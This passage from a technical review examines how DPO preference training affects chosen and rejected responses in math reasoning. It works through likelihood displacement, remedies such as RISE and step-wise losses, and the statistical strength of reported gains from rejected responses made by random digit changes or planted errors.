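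The gradient g⁺ is the direction in parameter space that raises the chosen response's log-probability fastest, g⁻ is the same for the rejected response, and C is positive. The product g⁺·g⁻ measures their overlap. If the squared lengths of g⁺ and g⁻ are 4 and 9 and the overlap is 5, the chosen log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected one by −4, in units of C. The margin grows by 3, but both responses become less likely. Yuan and colleagues often observed a longer gradient for the rejected response, which is necessary for both log-probabilities to fall. They also found that the overlap increases as two responses share more tokens, and an altered solution shares nearly all its tokens with the original.

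The 96 at the start of step 3 shows why. A small change in a token's score changes its log-probability in proportion to one minus its probability. For the 96, that quantity is 0.05 after the right product and 0.90 after the wrong one. If one parameter controls this score in both contexts, lowering the score slightly reduces the rejected solution's log-probability 18 times as much as the chosen one's. The margin widens, but the model becomes less likely to write 96 after the right product, where it is correct.

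Yuan and colleagues proved a version of this for pairs that differ in one token partway through. After one training step, the tokens before the difference keep their probability, the right token at the difference becomes more likely, and the identical tokens after it become less likely. The longer this identical ending is, the more probability the chosen response loses in total. The proof assumes that each later token is more likely after the right token than after the wrong one, which is plausible for sums. They then trained the small model GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen answer gained probability only when each answer was a single word. It lost some when both answers ended with the word "sentiment", and more when both ended with "sentiment based on my judgement".

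According to that analysis, training damages the continuation but leaves the right number itself safe. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that contradict the claim about the number. Using one prompt and one-token answers, the experiments produced likelihood displacement, the paper's term for a fall in the chosen response's probability. Training the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and forms of "Yes" were among the tokens whose probability rose most.

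The two results differ in what training may change. In the proof by Yuan and colleagues, training adjusts the next-token probabilities at each position directly. Razin and colleagues also let it change the hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model calculates all its next-token probabilities at once. The model compares that state with a stored vector for each token. A made-up case with two-number vectors shows the effect:

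- 96 has the vector (3, 1), 98 has (3, 0), and some third token, say 106, has (0, 3).
- With the hidden state at (1, 0), the three scores are 3, 3 and 0, and the probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02.
- To favour 96 over 98, training moves the state along the difference between their vectors, (0, 1).
- At (1, 2) the scores are 5, 3 and 6. The probabilities are now 0.26, 0.04 and 0.71.

The margin has grown by 2, but the model mostly writes 106. Subtracting the vector for 98 from the vector for 96 cancels what they share, so the remaining direction may align better with a third token than with 96. Razin and colleagues tested words, not numbers, so it is a guess that 96 and 98 behave this way in a real model, though their vectors are probably similar.

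However, similar wording is a poor predictor of the fall in the chosen response's probability. Razin and colleagues sorted pairs from a dataset of general chat responses by edit distance, trained on groups of 512, and found that the chosen responses gained probability in almost every group. A score based on hidden states did predict the fall. It is the inner product of the two responses' summed hidden states minus the squared length of the chosen response's sum. For a copy with one changed digit, the two sums are nearly equal, so the score is close to zero, the highest value possible for a rejected response whose sum has the same length as the chosen one's. By this measure altered solutions look risky, more because the model represents the two solutions alike than because few characters differ.

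Work from 2025 and 2026 adds conditions under which the fall occurs. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one. When the researchers trained on many pairs together, the updates for one pair interfered with related responses in others, which they suggest as a possible cause of displacement. Edit rules that turn one solution into many pairs would produce thousands of closely related responses. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that the lost probability can move to outputs outside the pair, particularly those that were already likely. In a maths problem, these would include the natural errors the model is most likely to make.

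Pipano and colleagues show that the DPO loss can also be derived from a weaker problem, in which the penalty for departing from the reference model covers only responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as both responses in a pair, every optimal solution to the weaker problem lowers the probability of each response in the pair to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference value. A response with a reference probability of 0.70 would fall to 0.26 or lower. DPO does not necessarily reach this worst case, but its loss is the same for the weaker problem and the intended one.

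A fall in the chosen response's probability can be harmless. If the model switches from "12 × 8 = 96" to "12 boxes of 8 pens make 96", the new solution is just as good. Razin and colleagues call such cases benign. The loss does not distinguish them from a switch to the wrong answer 106.

### Keeping the right answer likely

One remedy is to compare single steps. Lai and colleagues write the loss for step k, with the correct earlier steps placed in the prompt:

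$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s^+\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^+\mid x,s_{<k})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s^-\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^-\mid x,s_{<k})}\right)$$

They adopted it after finding that models trained with ordinary DPO on whole answers struggled to tell preferred answers from undesirable ones in a validation set, and that the gap between the two stopped growing. Their rejected steps were natural errors. For an edited pair, moving the shared steps into the prompt changes nothing by itself, because those steps cancel anyway. The benefit comes from cutting the solution off after the altered step, which removes the long identical continuation and the contradiction between steps 1 and 3. A word or two may still follow the number, as in "98 pens", so a little of the problem remains.

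The step-wise loss is still a difference between two log-probabilities, so the worked case above is untouched: 96 can still fall to 0.60. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues, whose method is called RISE, add a likelihood term:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Edit}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Full}}+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[r<0]\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}},\qquad r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}$$

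DPO-Edit is the step-wise loss on edited steps, with r also conditioned on the earlier steps. DPO-Full is the ordinary loss on pairs of complete solutions, one right and one wrong, that the model wrote itself. L_NLL is the supervised fine-tuning loss, −log π_θ(y⁺). The factor 1[r < 0] is 1 when the model being trained gives the chosen response a lower probability than the reference model does, and 0 otherwise.

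In the worked case r is −0.154, so the term is active. At the weight Xu and colleagues use, λ = 0.05, it adds 0.05 × 0.511 = 0.026, which brings the total loss to 0.527. That is still well under 0.693, so the term doesn't rule out the bad outcome, but it does change the direction of training. Early on, with β = 0.2, DPO pulls on each log-probability with a strength of 0.1, and the extra term raises the pull on the chosen one to 0.15. In the gradient example with squared lengths 4 and 9 and overlap 5, the chosen log-probability then changes by 1.5 × 4 − 5 = +1 instead of −1. RISE itself uses β = 0.4 for its smaller models, where the ratio of the pulls is only 1.25 and the chosen log-probability in the same example doesn't change.

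The term switches off at r = 0, so it returns the chosen response to its old probability and pushes no further. In RISE's own tests, leaving the term out lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points, which is a small effect for a safeguard against collapse. Either the collapse was mild in those models or accuracy is an insensitive measure of it.

An extra likelihood term that is always on has the opposite weakness. Cho and colleagues point out that DPO's pull shrinks towards zero as the margin grows while the added pull stays constant, so training gradually becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen texts. In their maps, weights of 0.01 and 0.1 did not correct DPO's fault, a weight of 1 did, and a weight of 10 moved the model far from the reference. They also examine DPO-Positive, which subtracts a penalty inside σ when r is negative. This raises the loss when the chosen response has a low probability,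 but a rejected probability of zero still minimises the loss, whatever non-zero probability the chosen response has.

Their own proposal limits how much training can lower the loss by suppressing the rejected response. In the loss, they replace the trained model's probability for that response with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities. With equal shares, cutting the probability of 98 from 0.05 to 0.005 counts only as a cut to 0.0275, so the loss in the worked case becomes 0.65 instead of 0.50. Even a cut to zero would count only as a halving. If every training step lowers this loss, the chosen response keeps at least half its reference probability, which is 0.35 for 96.

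Another approach is to drop pairs that are too similar. In tests on refusing harmful requests, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest hidden-state similarity scores, which raised refusal rates more than adding a likelihood term did. This is hard to apply to altered solutions, which are made to closely resemble the originals. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps similar pairs but takes them out of the DPO loss. Its method makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into an update. DPO's loss, by contrast, depends only on the difference between the two likelihoods. The reported gains over existing methods include win rates on general instruction-following, which don't show how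 well the method would work on solutions that differ by a single digit.

### What the loss rewards

Suppose a remedy works perfectly, so that the probability of 96 rises and that of 98 falls. The loss has then rewarded the model for putting the right token in that place. It depends only on the two probabilities, so it is the same whether the model recalled that 12 × 8 is 96, computed the product in its layers, or merely treated 98 as unusual after "12 × 8 =".

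Preference training also does not reward a written check. A solution that adds "8 × 12 is also 96, so step 1 holds" is neither the chosen text nor the rejected one, so its probability changes as a side effect of training on the pair. If the chosen solutions never contain a check, raising their probability leaves less for solutions that do.

A model can still learn arithmetic from these pairs. Thousands of pairs with different numbers all favour correct results, and a general ability to multiply would lower the loss on all of them, including those with products the model has never memorised. But relying on cues left by the edits would also lower the loss on many of them.

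A model can also have a high success rate at ranking the correct solution above the altered one without being better at solving problems. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes this point about DPO in general: the ranking depends only on how training has reweighted the two responses relative to the reference model, and both may have become less likely. In the worked case, the model ranks 96 above 98 by a wider margin than before but gets the product wrong more often.

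## Does changing digits at random improve accuracy?

In the one full experiment on random digit replacement, accuracy on grade-school problems was about three and a half percentage points higher than with fine-tuning alone. Lahlou and colleagues posted the results in June 2024 and published them at a conference in April 2025. The gain is close to what chance could produce, and the experiment does not show its cause.

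### What the model trained on

The main model was Falcon2-11B, an 11-billion-parameter base model from the Technology Innovation Institute. A base model has been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

The model was fine-tuned for three epochs on the 34,197 step examples from GSM8K, then trained with DPO for one epoch on the preference pairs, with β = 0.2 and the fine-tuned model as the reference. In each pair, the preferred response was the correct next step and the rejected response was a copy of that step with random digits. Both stages used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

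Some of these pairs involve no calculation. In the researchers' example, the last step is "The solution to the problem is 72", and the altered copy changes 72 to 13. The previous step already contains 72, so this pair rewards copying. If every problem has such a step, these pairs make up 7,473 of the 34,197 examples, or 22%.

Changing digits at random rarely pairs a correct result with a wrong one for the same calculation. For 12 × 8 = 96, the 1, the 2 and the 8 would all have to stay the same. Each does so one time in ten, so this happens in about one altered copy in a thousand. Usually the chosen and rejected steps differ from the first digit, where the model has to choose which number to copy from the problem. DPO can still make 96 more likely after "12 × 8 =", because the chosen step contains it, but ordinary fine-tuning does that too.

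### The scores

Lahlou and colleagues tested the models on four datasets and scored only the final answers. Besides GSM8K and AQuA, they used ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, and a last-letter task. In that task, a model joins the last letters of several words, so "Ada Byron" gives "an". The models saw worked examples before each question, 25 for ARC and five for each of the other datasets.

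| Test | Problems | Base model | Fine-tuned | DPO with random digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 54.66% | 55.43% | 58.91% |
| AQuA | 254 | 31.50% | 30.71% | 35.04% |
| ARC | 1,172 | 76.11% | 75.60% | 76.02% |
| Last letters | 500 | 16.67% | 17.34% | 18.67% |

The paper's abstract reports relative gains of up to 8.47% on GSM8K and 18.73% on AQuA. Both compare the best DPO run with the base model, which had no fine-tuning. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 54.66% to 59.29%, or 4.63 percentage points, in a run with three rejected steps for each chosen one. On AQuA, it rose from 31.50% to 37.40%, or 15 more problems solved out of 254, in a run trained on AQuA instead of GSM8K.

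A third relative gain, 14.41% on AQuA for the run in the table, seems to come from a subtraction error. In the first version of the paper, Lahlou and colleagues gave the gain as 4.54 points, which is 14.41% of 31.50. But the increase from 31.50 to 35.04 is 3.54 points, a relative gain of 11.2%.

The researchers conclude that DPO with random digits "instills reasoning skills in the base model", partly because scores rose on AQuA and the last-letter task, which were not in the training data. The last-letter evidence is very weak. The three scores match 25, 26 and 28 correct answers out of 150, but none matches a whole number out of 500. If the test had 150 problems, the DPO model solved two more than the fine-tuned model. On ARC, the DPO model solved one problem fewer than the base model.

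The AQuA comparison also depends on how long the fine-tuning lasted. After one pass over the GSM8K examples instead of three, the fine-tuned model scored 33.46% on AQuA, only four problems behind the DPO model.

### Rejected steps from weaker models

The rejected steps written by other models came from Gemma-2B, Llama-7B and, in what the researchers call the iterative approach, the Falcon2-11B model already trained with DPO. In all the runs below, the researchers replaced the digits in these steps too.

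| Source of rejected steps | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps, one per chosen step | 58.91% | 35.04% | 76.02% |
| Correct steps, three per chosen step | 59.29% | 33.07% | 76.79% |
| Gemma-2B, one | 53.68% | 29.92% | 75.94% |
| Gemma-2B, three | 51.40% | 35.04% | 76.45% |
| Llama-7B, one | 56.10% | 30.71% | 77.05% |
| Llama-7B, three | 54.51% | 29.58% | 76.19% |
| Iterative | 55.65% | 33.46% | 76.28% |
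| Llama-7B and correct steps, one of each | 56.55% | 32.68% | 77.47% |
| Llama-7B and correct steps, three of each | 56.48% | 30.31% | 77.70% |

On GSM8K, every run with model-written steps did worse than the runs with only digit changes. Both Gemma runs scored below the fine-tuned model's 55.43%, and tripling the number of Gemma steps lowered accuracy. With Llama's steps, accuracy was 54.51% when Lahlou and colleagues left the digits unchanged and 56.10% when they changed them at random.

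The benefit of changing digits at random is surprising if realistic errors make the best rejected responses. One possible reason is that a weaker model's step differs from the chosen step in wording as well as numbers. Training can then lower the loss by favouring the phrasing of GSM8K's writers, which won't help the model calculate. When only the digits change, both steps have the same wording.

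On ARC, the model-written steps give the best score, 77.70%. That is 1.6 points above the base model, less than the standard error of the difference (1.7 points).

### Other models, data and losses

With Mistral-7B as the base model, GSM8K accuracy started much lower, at 38.51%, and fine-tuning raised it to 39.12%. DPO with random digits then raised it to 42.68%, a gain of 3.56 points over fine-tuning, close to Falcon's 3.48. Using three rejected steps per chosen step gave 42.76%, which is one more problem solved. Using Llama-7B's steps as the rejected ones gave 41.69%, and mixing them with altered correct steps gave 40.03%.

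The researchers also built the training data from AQuA. Fine-tuning on it did not change Falcon's AQuA score of 31.50%, but DPO with random digits in the rejected responses raised it to 37.40%. The DPO model scored 57.70% on GSM8K, compared with 54.89% after fine-tuning on AQuA. Using Llama-7B's steps as the rejected responses instead gave lower scores, 33.86% on AQuA and 55.57% on GSM8K.

Three other preference losses did worse than DPO on the GSM8K pairs with random digits. IPO, which targets a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, reached 56.40% accuracy. KTO, which learns from responses labelled good or bad one at a time, reached 54.59%. ORPO, which combines fine-tuning and preference training in one stage, reached 55.42%.

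The ORPO figure is weak evidence of how well that method works, because the training seems to have hardly changed the model. ORPO's best result came at the smallest preference weight and learning rate the researchers tried, and that learning rate was 800 times lower than DPO's. The score is also within 0.01 points of the fine-tuned model's.

Two smaller tests changed the text in the pairs. In the first, both responses continued to the end of the solution, so the rejected one had an altered step followed by the rest of the original steps. Accuracy fell from 58.30% to 57.01%. The previous section's analysis of long identical endings predicts a fall, but the difference is only 17 problems, and fine-tuning on the longer responses also lowered accuracy by 0.62 points.

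The second test put three worked examples before each training prompt, making the prompts more like those in the final test. The fine-tuned model improved slightly, to 55.95%, but DPO, which had raised accuracy without the examples, lowered it to 50.11%, below the base model. DPO can make the chosen response less likely along with the rejected one, which might explain the fall, but Lahlou and colleagues report no probabilities for either response.

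### Sampling error

A test of 1,319 problems is a sample of all the problems someone could have written, so a different sample would give somewhat different scores. If two runs are independent, with accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n problems each, the standard error of the difference between them is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For the fine-tuned and DPO models on GSM8K, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √[(0.247 + 0.242)/1,319] = 0.0193, or 1.93 points. The gain of 3.48 points is 1.8 standard errors, and researchers usually require about two to call a difference statistically significant.

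The table gives the same calculation for the other digit-replacement results, with GSM8K as the training data unless stated.

| Run and test | Gain over base (points) | In standard errors | Gain over fine-tuned (points) | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, GSM8K | 4.25 | 2.2 | 3.48 | 1.8 |
| Falcon, GSM8K, three rejected steps | 4.63 | 2.4 | 3.86 | 2.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 4.17 | 2.2 | 3.56 | 1.9 |
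| Falcon, AQuA | 3.54 | 0.8 | 4.33 | 1.0 |
| Falcon, AQuA, trained on AQuA | 5.90 | 1.4 | 5.90 | 1.4 |
| Falcon, ARC | −0.09 | 0.0 | 0.42 | 0.2 |
| Falcon, last letters | 2.00 | 0.8 | 1.33 | 0.5 |

Only the GSM8K gains over the base model are clearly larger than two standard errors, and they include the effect of fine-tuning. When the run with three rejected steps is compared with the fine-tuned model, its gain on GSM8K barely reaches two standard errors. No gain on the other tests is close to that. The 18.73% gain in the abstract, which is on AQuA, is 1.4 standard errors because AQuA's test set is small.

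The assumption of independence is probably too strict here. Both models answered the same problems, and the DPO model began as a copy of the fine-tuned one, so they probably succeed and fail on many of the same problems. The DPO model solved 777 and the fine-tuned model about 731, a net gain of about 46. If exactly one of the models is right on d problems, the standard error of the gain is about √d, so the gain exceeds two standard errors if d is below 529, or 40% of the test. For independent models with these scores, d would be about 647. If d were 300, the gain would be 2.7 standard errors.

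Counting the disagreements requires each model's answer to every problem. The evaluation commands on the paper's code page, *Preference Optimization on Reasoning Traces (PORT)* by abdalgader-a, save those answers, so the researchers could have run this paired test, but they didn't publish one.

The Mistral result is also evidence of a real effect. The two models' gains over fine-tuning average 3.5 points, with a standard error of 1.4 if the two comparisons are independent. They aren't entirely independent, because they share test problems and training data, but two chance gains of almost the same size seem less likely than one.

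The choice of settings may instead have inflated DPO's score. Lahlou and colleagues picked DPO's β, learning rate and number of passes by comparing accuracy on the GSM8K test set, the same 1,319 problems that produced the headline scores. Some settings may have won because they happened to suit those problems. Tuning on a few hundred problems held back from the 7,473 in the training set would have avoided this. The researchers also tuned the fine-tuning stage on GSM8K accuracy, using a smaller model, so part of the bias may cancel when comparing DPO with fine-tuning.

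### Missing controls

These calculations don't account for randomness in training. A run with a different random seed would draw different digits and change the order of the pairs. The paper reports no repeated runs, but it gives two scores for what seems to be the same set-up, 58.91% in the main results and 58.30% in the appendix, a difference of eight problems. If the lower figure is right, the gain over fine-tuning shrinks to 2.87 points, or 1.5 standard errors.

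The experiments also lack a run with the same amount of further training on the chosen steps and no rejected steps. DPO gave the model a fourth pass over most of the correct steps, at a new learning rate, and that pass alone could account for some of the gain. The weaker-model runs used the same loss and took their chosen steps from the same solutions, but their accuracy ranged from 51.40% to 56.55%, so the choice of rejected steps clearly matters. However, a bad set of rejected steps can lower accuracy, so those runs don't show how much the extra pass would have added by itself.

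Work from the same period gives another reason to want this control. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a model on pairs of its own competing solutions and found it crucial to add a likelihood term for the winning solution to the DPO loss. Rejected solutions may therefore need to be combined with ordinary training on the correct ones, and a single experiment that uses both cannot separate their effects.

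It would also help to test label-preserving edits, which leave the rejected step correct. A program could generate thousands of pairs in which, for example, 12 × 8 = 96 is chosen and 8 × 12 = 96 is rejected. If training on them raised accuracy as much as random digits did, the wrong digits could not be the reason for the gain. The closest run in the paper used Llama's unaltered steps, some of which are correct, as the rejected responses, and it scored 0.92 points below fine-tuning. The comparison is rough, because those steps also differ from the chosen ones in wording and often contain real errors.

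The paper has no test of error detection either. Final-answer accuracy could rise because a model copies numbers from the question more reliably, even if it is no better at noticing a false sum. A suitable test is easy to make. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to write solutions to GSM8K problems, and a program to shift integers by 1, double them or halve them until exactly half of the statements were wrong. Asking the fine-tuned and DPO models to judge statements like these would show whether DPO had improved error detection, at least for planted errors.

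### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the digit experiment on the same or newer models. Falcon2-11B and Mistral-7B solved between 40% and 60% of grade-school problems, so they had many mistakes to correct. A model that rarely miscopies a number or miscalculates a product has less to gain from these pairs, but we can't tell from the 2024 results how much less.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the closest later test. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K with a reward learned from expert solutions, and added solutions with altered numbers to the examples that shape the reward. The model solved 58% of problems at the first attempt when the altered solutions were included (95% interval 56% to 59%) and 56% when they were not (55% to 58%). The difference is in the same direction as the one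 Lahlou and colleagues found, but the intervals overlap, and a learned reward is a different method from DPO.

The same experiment measured how well the reward separated good reasoning from bad, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Altering numbers raised this score only from 77 to 78. Adding number swaps raised it to 84 and adding changes to symbols raised it to 85, but neither raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt above 56%.

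*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) fine-tunes a model on altered, faulty GSM8K solutions as if they were good examples, then applies reinforcement learning to test whether the model can recover. It does not test whether changing digits at random produces useful rejected responses.

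## Do edits that imitate real mistakes work better than random ones?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing the same model trained on random edits and on realistic ones. The closest evidence comes from RISE, in which Xu and colleagues had a model insert realistic mistakes into its own correct steps. RISE raised the share of MATH problems a 7-billion-parameter model solved from 52.2% to 59.9%, but most of that gain also appears without the edited pairs.

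### How RISE builds its pairs

Xu and colleagues took 8,888 maths problems, more than half of them from AQuA and the rest taken or rewritten from GSM8K and MATH. They discarded the written solutions and had the model attempt each problem five times. If a problem had both right and wrong attempts, they paired one of each as an ordinary preference pair. This excluded problems that the model always or never solved. When they sampled more attempts to include more problems, accuracy fell, perhaps because the model solved the added problems almost always or almost never.

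For each step of the correct solution, the same model then received the problem, the earlier steps and the step itself, with a request to corrupt that step in one of five ways chosen at random. The examples below apply each of the five ways to the pen problem, written on one line as 12 × 8 + 5 × 6 − 40 = 86.

| Error to plant | Operation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | Replace | 12 × 8 + 5 × 6 − 40 = 96 |
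| Wrong substitution | Replace | 12 × 6 + 5 × 6 − 40 = 62 |
| Omitted term | Delete | 12 × 8 + 5 × 6 = 86 |
| Wrong order | Swap | 12 × 8 + 40 − 5 × 6 = 86 |
| Wrong symbol | Replace | 12 × 8 + 5 × 6 + 40 = 86 |

Four of the five printed prompts, all except the one for wrong symbols, also tell the model not to state that errors have been made. Without that instruction, the model might add a remark such as "this is now incorrect", an obvious sign of editing.

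An edit-distance filter then discards pairs that differ too much. The researchers tried limits from 0.01 to 0.2, presumably measured as a share of the text's length. The main results use 0.05, which would allow a 200-character step to differ from the original in at most nine characters. Accuracy on MATH was 59.9% with that limit and 59.3% at both ends of the range, so the choice of limit matters little.

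For each problem, the researchers drew one edited pair at random for the Qwen2 models and three for the Llama-3.1 models, whose solutions are about three steps longer. They trained on both these and the ordinary pairs, and added the likelihood term to the loss.

Realism is not the only difference between these pairs and the random-digit pairs of Lahlou and colleagues. The chosen step is in the model's own words, and a model that has read the problem decides what to change. Because the change is small, the chosen and rejected steps are often identical up to the point where one has the right number and the other has a wrong one. This almost never happens when a program redraws every digit.

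### The headline gains

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 85.4 → 88.4 | 52.2 → 59.9 | 66.5 → 69.7 | 89.3 → 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0 → 87.9 | 48.3 → 51.0 | 55.9 → 61.4 | 85.7 → 87.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 93.1 → 94.0 | 68.8 → 69.8 | 78.3 → 79.1 | 93.1 → 93.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.9 → 95.2 | 65.0 → 66.4 | 77.1 → 78.7 | 93.0 → 93.5 |

The figures are the percentages of problems that each instruction-tuned model solved before and after RISE. SVAMP is a set of simple word problems that were not in the training data. Xu and colleagues report a gain of 7.9 points on MATH for Qwen2-7B, but the two scores differ by 7.7.

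The gains shrink at 70 and 72 billion parameters, partly because larger models make fewer mistakes. RISE cut the number of MATH problems answered wrongly by 5% for the small Llama and 4% for the large one, so the relative gain hardly declined. For Qwen2, the reduction fell from 16% for the small model to 3% for the large one. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 is therefore the exception among the four models, and the headline result comes from it.

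Training changed the two large models' scores on competition problems only slightly. Each solved as many of the 30 AIME problems after training as before. On Odyssey-MATH, a set of 387 hard problems, Qwen2-72B rose from 45.7% to 49.4% and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 60.4% to 60.0%.

### What the edits add

RISE combines correct solutions, ordinary wrong solutions, edited steps and a likelihood term. The researchers also trained Qwen2-7B with some of these parts left out, and separately with ordinary fine-tuning on the same chosen solutions.

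| Training of Qwen2-7B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 52.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions | 87.8% | 59.1% |
| Ordinary pairs only | 88.3% | 58.2% |
| Edited pairs only | 88.0% | 58.1% |
| Both kinds, no likelihood term | 88.2% | 59.4% |
| Full RISE | 88.4% | 59.9% |

Edited pairs alone raised MATH accuracy by 5.9 points, and ordinary pairs alone raised it by 6.0. Adding the edited pairs to the ordinary ones raised it by only another 1.7 points. On GSM8K, adding them raised accuracy by 0.1 points, or one or two problems.

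The fine-tuned version weakens the case for the edits more than any other result. It learned from the model's own correct solutions, with no rejected text, and gained 6.9 points on MATH, more than either kind of pair gave alone. RISE gained 7.7 points, 0.8 more than fine-tuning, or 40 problems in 5,000. The standard error of a difference between two independent runs on MATH is about one point at these scores, though a paired comparison could be more precise.

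Fine-tuning did lower scores on other tasks. The share of correct cells in a set of logic puzzles fell from 21.5% to 12.5%, and the score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 43.9% to 31.1%. RISE raised these scores to 23.2% and 47.5%. Ordinary DPO changed them much less than fine-tuning did, to 20.8% and 45.1%, so RISE avoids these losses mostly because it uses preference training, not because of the edits.

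Other set-ups give a similar picture of what the edits contribute. The table shows the accuracy of RISE minus that of ordinary DPO.

| Set-up | GSM8K (points) | MATH (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2-7B, other training problems | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 | 0.1 |

All ten differences favour RISE, averaging about 0.9 points on each test. That consistency is better evidence than any single row, and suggests that the edits have some effect. However, RISE also trains on more pairs, twice as many as ordinary DPO for Qwen2-7B and four times as many for Llama. The researchers also judged settings such as the number of edited pairs by accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, the same tests used for the main results, which may slightly overstate RISE's advantage.

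### Does the kind of mistake matter?

If edits help because they imitate real mistakes, the type of mistake should matter. Xu and colleagues tested this in Qwen2-7B by changing the prompts. The model scored 59.0% on MATH when trained mostly on planted calculation errors, 58.6% when trained mostly on substitutions, and 58.7% when trained mostly on omitted terms. It scored 59.9% with the random mixture, so variety may help.

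In another run, the researchers asked the model to introduce an error without specifying a type. Accuracy was 59.7% on MATH and 88.3% on GSM8K, 0.2 and 0.1 points lower than with the designed prompts, so listing the five observed error types added almost nothing. This is probably because a model asked for any error still writes a plausible one. The run therefore doesn't show whether plausible errors work better than implausible ones. Testing that would require a run in which a program scrambled the digits in the same steps.

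Lahlou and colleagues' results don't fill the gap. On GSM8K, their random digits beat fine-tuning by 3.5 points and RISE beat it by 0.6, but their fine-tuned model got 45% of the problems wrong, compared with 12% for RISE's fine-tuned Qwen2-7B. Random digits therefore removed 8% of the errors and RISE removed 5%. Neither gain is statistically reliable, and RISE's amounts to eight problems.

Xu and colleagues also examined whether the targeted mistakes became rarer. They gave GPT-4o each problem, the model's solution and the reference answer, and asked it to find and classify the first error. GPT-4o was right in 46 of 50 manually checked cases. The five targeted kinds of mistake fell further overall with RISE than with ordinary DPO, and two of them, wrong substitutions and omitted terms, fell only with RISE.

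Other errors, mainly misunderstandings of the problem or of a concept, increased after preference training, though slightly less with RISE. The overall scores imply that Qwen2-7B's wrong answers on MATH fell from about 2,390 to 2,005, a drop of about 385. If each wrong solution counts once and the other errors did increase, the targeted slips must have fallen by at least that many. That fits the method's purpose, but the researchers did not classify the errors of the fine-tuned model, which had 2,045 wrong answers, so practice on correct solutions might have reduced the same slips.

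### Rejecting the model's own mistakes

Planting an error means guessing what mistakes the model might make, whereas other methods use the model's own incorrect solutions as the rejected responses.

In Step-DPO, Lai and colleagues use the first error in a wrong solution, located by GPT-4 or a person, as the rejected response. With 5,000 pairs for each method, ordinary DPO raised the MATH accuracy of a fine-tuned Qwen2-7B from 54.8% to 55.0%, and Step-DPO raised it to 55.8%. The accuracy of a fine-tuned Qwen2-72B rose from 61.7% to 62.5% with DPO and to 64.1% with Step-DPO. The larger model gained more, the reverse of the pattern in RISE. Lai and colleagues suggest that larger models have potential that fine-tuning has not reached.

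Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Step-Controlled DPO*, introduced errors after a known step, so no reader had to find them. They kept a correct solution up to some step k and had the model rewrite the rest at a higher temperature. Above a temperature of 1, a model picks unlikely tokens more often than its own probabilities dictate. Starting with a high temperature produced garbled text, so the researchers started at 1.1 and added 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4. They sampled until a rewritten ending reached a wrong answer, then applied the loss only to the steps after k.

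This method produces natural errors under artificial conditions. An error's position is also less exact than an edit's, because the mistake can come several steps after k. The method assumes that solutions with correct answers have correct steps. The researchers checked 87 such solutions and found errors in only 2 of the 369 steps. RISE relies on the same assumption.

Lu and colleagues ran DPO on as many ordinary pairs as their method used in total, a control that RISE lacks. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, then MATH.

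| Starting model | Fine-tuned | DPO | DPO, equal data | Step-Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, own data | 76.8 / 43.2 | 78.8 / 45.1 | 79.0 / 45.7 | 80.1 / 47.7 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7 / 28.2 | 81.0 / 28.7 | 81.4 / 29.0 | 81.7 / 29.3 |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 78.1 / 39.3 | 79.2 / 42.9 | 78.3 / 41.1 | 80.4 / 43.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | 86.4 / 55.8 | 87.0 / 57.6 | 88.2 / 57.5 | 88.5 / 58.1 |

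RISE scores 0.3 to 2.2 points higher on MATH than DPO with equal data. Adding more ordinary pairs did not reliably help, and it lowered both scores for the MathCoder model. This makes it less likely that RISE's advantage comes only from having more pairs, although the models and data are different.

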